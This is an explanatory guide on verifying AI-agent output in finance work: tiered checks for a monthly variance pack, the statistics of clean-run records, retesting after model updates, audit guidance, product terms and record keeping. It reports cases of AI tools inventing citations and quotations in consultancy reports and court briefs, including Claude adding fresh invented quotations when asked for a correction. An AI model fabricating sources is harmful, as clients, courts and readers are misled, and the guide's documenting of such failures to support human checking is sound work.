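Suppose the memo describes the $48,000 overspend in Facilities as a one-off relocation cost, when $30,000 of it is a rent increase that will recur every month (an invented fault). All the totals are right, so only someone who reads the lease or asks the department would notice. The consequences depend on where the memo goes:

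| Use | What the error could do | Can anyone undo it? | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | The analyst misunderstands one variance | Yes, she corrects her notes | Control totals, and the source of anything she plans to rely on |
| Internal meeting | The finance director doesn't ask Facilities to save money | Mostly, if a correction reaches everyone within days | Comparison of all 400 figures, and the sources for the large variances |
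| Board paper | The board approves a budget that is $360,000 a year too low | Only until the company commits the money | Every check, with each reason confirmed by the department head, and a second reader |
| Published filing | Investors or lenders misjudge the company's costs | No, they may already have acted | Every check, then the company's usual accounting, legal and audit review |

The analyst needs the full set of checks when an error would be both serious and hard to reverse. Some errors are only one of these, such as a misspelled name in a filing, which can be permanent but harmless, or a wrong figure in a draft forecast, which can be serious but easy to correct. For a filing, she should treat the pack only as a working paper, and the accountants should take the published figures from the accounting system.

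The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, recommends a similar approach. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) bases the amount of review on the risk that remains after a firm has designed and tested a tool, and on the risk to the audit if a reviewer misses a fault. In one of its hypothetical examples, a model summarises board minutes and the auditor still has to read the minutes. In the other, a more complex tool scores contracts for risk, and nobody reviews the individual scores. The firm accepts this because the scores only determine which contracts the auditor tests, and because it has tested the tool on many kinds of contract. A risky contract with a low score could still go untested, so the firm depends heavily on its earlier tests of the tool.

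People also reuse documents for purposes that the author didn't plan. If a manager forwards the analyst's private notes to the board, the board gets a document that has had only the lightest check. The analyst can reduce this risk by writing the status on the first page, for example "Totals checked, reasons not checked, for the meeting on 12 November only".

### What a record of good runs proves

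An agent that has returned good packs for two years seems to need less checking, but a clean record proves less than most people would expect. Let q be the chance that a pack contains a fault. If q is the same every month and the months are independent, the chance of n faultless packs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent standard rules out any value of q that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value it doesn't rule out is therefore:

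(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 faultless runs, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, so the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, though it may be much lower. An agent that gets one pack in 20 wrong still has a 21 percent chance of producing 30 good ones in a row.

To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, the analyst needs enough fault-free runs that 0.95ⁿ is less than 0.05. That means n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, or 59 runs. For a rate below 1 percent, she needs 299. At one pack a month, 30 runs take two and a half years, 59 take almost five years and 299 take almost 25. If one run has a fault, she needs 93 runs instead of 59 to conclude that the rate is below 5 percent.

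She can collect runs faster by adding trials on closed months. The calculation is valid only under certain conditions, though:

- **The tasks are similar.** Thirty ordinary months say little about a year-end pack with accruals and late adjustments. Nor can she run October's ledgers 30 times, because agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task.
- **Someone has really checked each run.** If she checked only 15 of the 30 packs, the limit is 18.1 percent, not 9.5. If she checked them all but her check finds only 80 percent of faulty packs, it is 11.9 percent.
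- **The model and the harness haven't changed.** A record from one model is weak evidence about the next.

Whether the record justifies a lighter check depends on how much time a missed fault would waste. If it wastes 60 hours, as in the earlier example, a failure rate of 9.5 percent would waste an average of 5.7 hours per pack, far more than the 1.5 hours she spends checking. If a fault in a pack for an internal meeting wastes only five hours, the average loss is about half an hour, and a lighter check makes sense. If she stops checking altogether, she can no longer add to the record, because she doesn't know which packs were good.

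### After a product update

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the makers update these products often. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allows the company to update its apps automatically and without advance notice. Updates usually improve a product, but not on every task, as GPT-6 Astra's lower score on GDPval-AA showed.

The FRC suggests that audit firms consider recertifying a tool when an update materially changes its performance, when they want to use it for something different, when they notice problems, or simply after a certain time. The analyst can do this on a small scale by keeping a set of her own old tasks and rerunning them. The FRC advises firms to test ordinary cases, unusual ones and known weaknesses, and the firm in its contract example also tests ambiguous cases to see whether the tool refers them to a person. For the variance pack, six tasks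 could cover most of this:

| Old task | What she looks for |
|---|---|
| An ordinary month | All 400 figures match the approved pack |
| The last year-end pack | The adjustments are in the right month |
| A month with credit notes and invoices in euros | Signs and conversions are right |
| A month that the agent once got wrong | The old fault hasn't returned |
| A month with three new account codes | The agent asks where they belong |
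| A folder with one ledger removed | The agent reports the missing ledger |

For each task, she saves the original ledgers, the brief and the approved figures. She keeps the approved figures out of the agent's folder, as in her first trial, and turns off the agent's memory so that nothing carries over from an earlier run. A script can compare the figures in minutes, but she has to read the agent's questions and explanations herself.

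Six tasks can reveal only a large drop in reliability. If an update made the agent fail on 40 percent of such tasks, it would pass all six less than 5 percent of the time, but at a 10 percent failure rate it would still pass them all 53 percent of the time. After an update, she should start a new count of runs and return to full checking even if all six tasks pass. For a board paper, she could also prepare the first pack by hand, as audit teams often do their usual work in full while they try out a new tool.

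She should also rerun the tests when she changes the brief, the folder instructions or the connected tools. She may not notice an update, so it is worth repeating the tests every few months anyway.

### What happened when people didn't check

The best-known failures involve consultants' reports and court filings. Deloitte's A$440,000 report on Australia's welfare system, published in July 2025, cited three academic works that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, identified the errors (Storyboard18, *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*). Deloitte replaced the report, deleted more than a dozen false references and footnotes, and repaid part of its fee.

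Deloitte disclosed that it had used a "tool chain" based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the government department had licensed, according to Accounting Times. The term could mean several steps of processing, but nobody has identified an agent product. Deloitte didn't attribute the errors to the AI, and both the firm and the department said the recommendations still stood.

Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* describes a C$1.6 million health plan that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, in which a local news outlet found at least four references to nonexistent sources. In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in loyalty programmes after GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, checked its 27 citations. Sixteen of the sources didn't exist, and another four may not have been online. By then, The Canberra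 Times had used the report in a news story, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*.

KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026, eight months after publishing it. GPTZero found that only five of its 45 citations correctly pointed to the source, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations said the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. There is no public evidence that an AI agent wrote the report. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists.

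Courts have imposed heavier penalties. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but hadn't checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, which ended the case, and in October ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In an Oregon dispute over a family winery, the opposing side noticed two invented cases. The lawyers who had cited them filed a correction and then a brief with six more. The court dismissed the action and imposed penalties of more than $100,000, according to Mondaq's *Use Of AI-hallucinated Cases Results In $100K In Penalties*. Neither account names an agent product.

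A smaller case from Louisiana is closer to the analyst's situation. A law clerk found invented quotations in a brief that Claude had drafted. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), which describes the tool as a chatbot, reports that the judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The first check had worked, but the lawyer treated the corrected draft as if it had been checked too.

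Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026 (Vaquill, 2026). Members of the public contribute cases, so better reporting may explain part of the rise. The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings are wrong, because nobody counts the filings without errors.

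Most filings for which the database identifies the AI tool came from ordinary chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. These cases therefore show what happens when people don't check the output, but not how often office agents make mistakes. Joe Patrice, a journalist and former lawyer, told KIOS that he expects agents to make checking harder because they hide the intermediate steps (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026).

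The public cases also give a distorted picture of which errors matter. Invented references get discovered because an academic, a judge or an opposing lawyer can look them up. Only people inside the analyst's company can check why Training spent less than its budget, so a false reason in her memo might never become public, even if it led to a bad decision.

### What professions and regulators require

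AI hasn't changed lawyers' basic duty in American federal courts, where Rule 11 requires them to read the authorities they rely on and confirm that they exist. The New York judge wrote that the lawyer would have broken this rule even if his explanation had been entirely true. One state has gone further and changed its court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

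Some courts also require lawyers to label work produced with AI. Patrice expects such labels to become useless once AI is part of nearly all office software, since every document would then carry one. A label can make a reader more careful, but she still won't know which claims someone has checked. For the variance pack, a list of checks would be more useful than a notice that an agent helped.

The FRC has published what it calls the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. It states that "the human auditor is always accountable" (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). Reviewers need to know enough to recognise a fault, and they may need to form their own view and compare it with the tool's output. The FRC sets no acceptable failure rate and leaves the amount of review to professional judgement. Its guidance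 covers British audit firms rather than company finance departments, but the analyst's auditors may ask her questions based on it.

Consultants have no comparable regulator, so their duties come mainly from their contracts, general law and their firms' own policies. The Management Consultancies Association, a British trade body whose members include the four largest accounting firms, says its members combine AI with human expertise to keep their work accurate. KPMG told reporters it expects staff to validate content and verify independent sources. KPMG's withdrawal of its report suggests that such a policy achieves little unless someone has to show that the check took place.

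### What the products' terms say

The makers place responsibility on the user. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, which cover individual plans such as Claude Pro, users are responsible for all actions Claude takes for them and should not rely on its output without independently confirming that it is accurate. Where the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. On the $20 monthly plan, that is $120. Business customers have separate commercial terms.

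OpenAI's business terms make the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the output and for evaluating its accuracy, with human review "as appropriate" (OpenAI). Individual users must evaluate output before they use or share it. They also may not use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including employment decisions. For example, they couldn't use the agent's analysis to decide which member of the Marketing team loses their job.

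These terms divide responsibility between the maker and the customer. The company still has to decide whether the analyst, her manager or the finance director answers for a wrong figure.

### Naming the approver

Several people at a company can review a document without any of them checking its sources. In an Illinois case from December 2025, a partner at a law firm drafted text with ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer didn't consider checking the cited cases part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

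An approver also needs time to read the document. In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility. The judge fined only the other two (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

The pack should therefore have one named approver, who receives it and a list of what the analyst has and hasn't checked early enough to send the pack back. The analyst can approve her own notes, and she or her manager can approve a pack for an internal meeting. The finance director should approve a board paper, and whoever signs the company's filings should approve anything the company publishes.

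### What to keep

If someone questions a figure in March, the analyst needs to be able to reconstruct how it got into October's pack. She should keep:

| Record | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The instructions, later messages and her answers to the agent's questions | Did the agent misunderstand, or did she ask for the wrong thing? |
| Sources | Unaltered copies of the ledgers, budget and notes, with the export date | Was the figure wrong in the accounting system already? |
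| Versions | The product, model, settings and date, and both the agent's files and the final ones | Did an update or a later correction introduce the error? |
| Checks | What she compared, what she found, what she corrected and what she left unchecked | Could her checks have found this error? |
| Approval | The approver's name, the date and the permitted use | Who accepted the pack, and for what purpose? |

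The second half of the table can fit on one page. An invented example for the October pack:

> **October variance pack, version 3.** Claude Cowork, using Opus 5.5, prepared this pack on 9 November. All 400 figures match the ledgers and the January budget. One invoice in euros was corrected in Software. The sources for all nine large variances were read, but nobody checked whether the reason given for Marketing is complete. The finance manager approved the pack on 11 November for the internal meeting only.

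The FRC's examples divide records similarly. The auditor notes on the audit file that the team used an AI tool and how the output affected the work, while the firm keeps the technical documentation centrally.

The trace is also worth keeping, but the analyst may not be able to retrieve it later. Anthropic's records for compliance teams once left out Cowork, according to Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a test version, for customers on the Enterprise plan, that now includes prompts, responses and tool activity from Cowork sessions. The analyst's company has to switch on the recording before the work starts, because Anthropic can't recover missing records afterwards. An analyst on a cheaper plan should save the conversation with the other files on the day the run ends.
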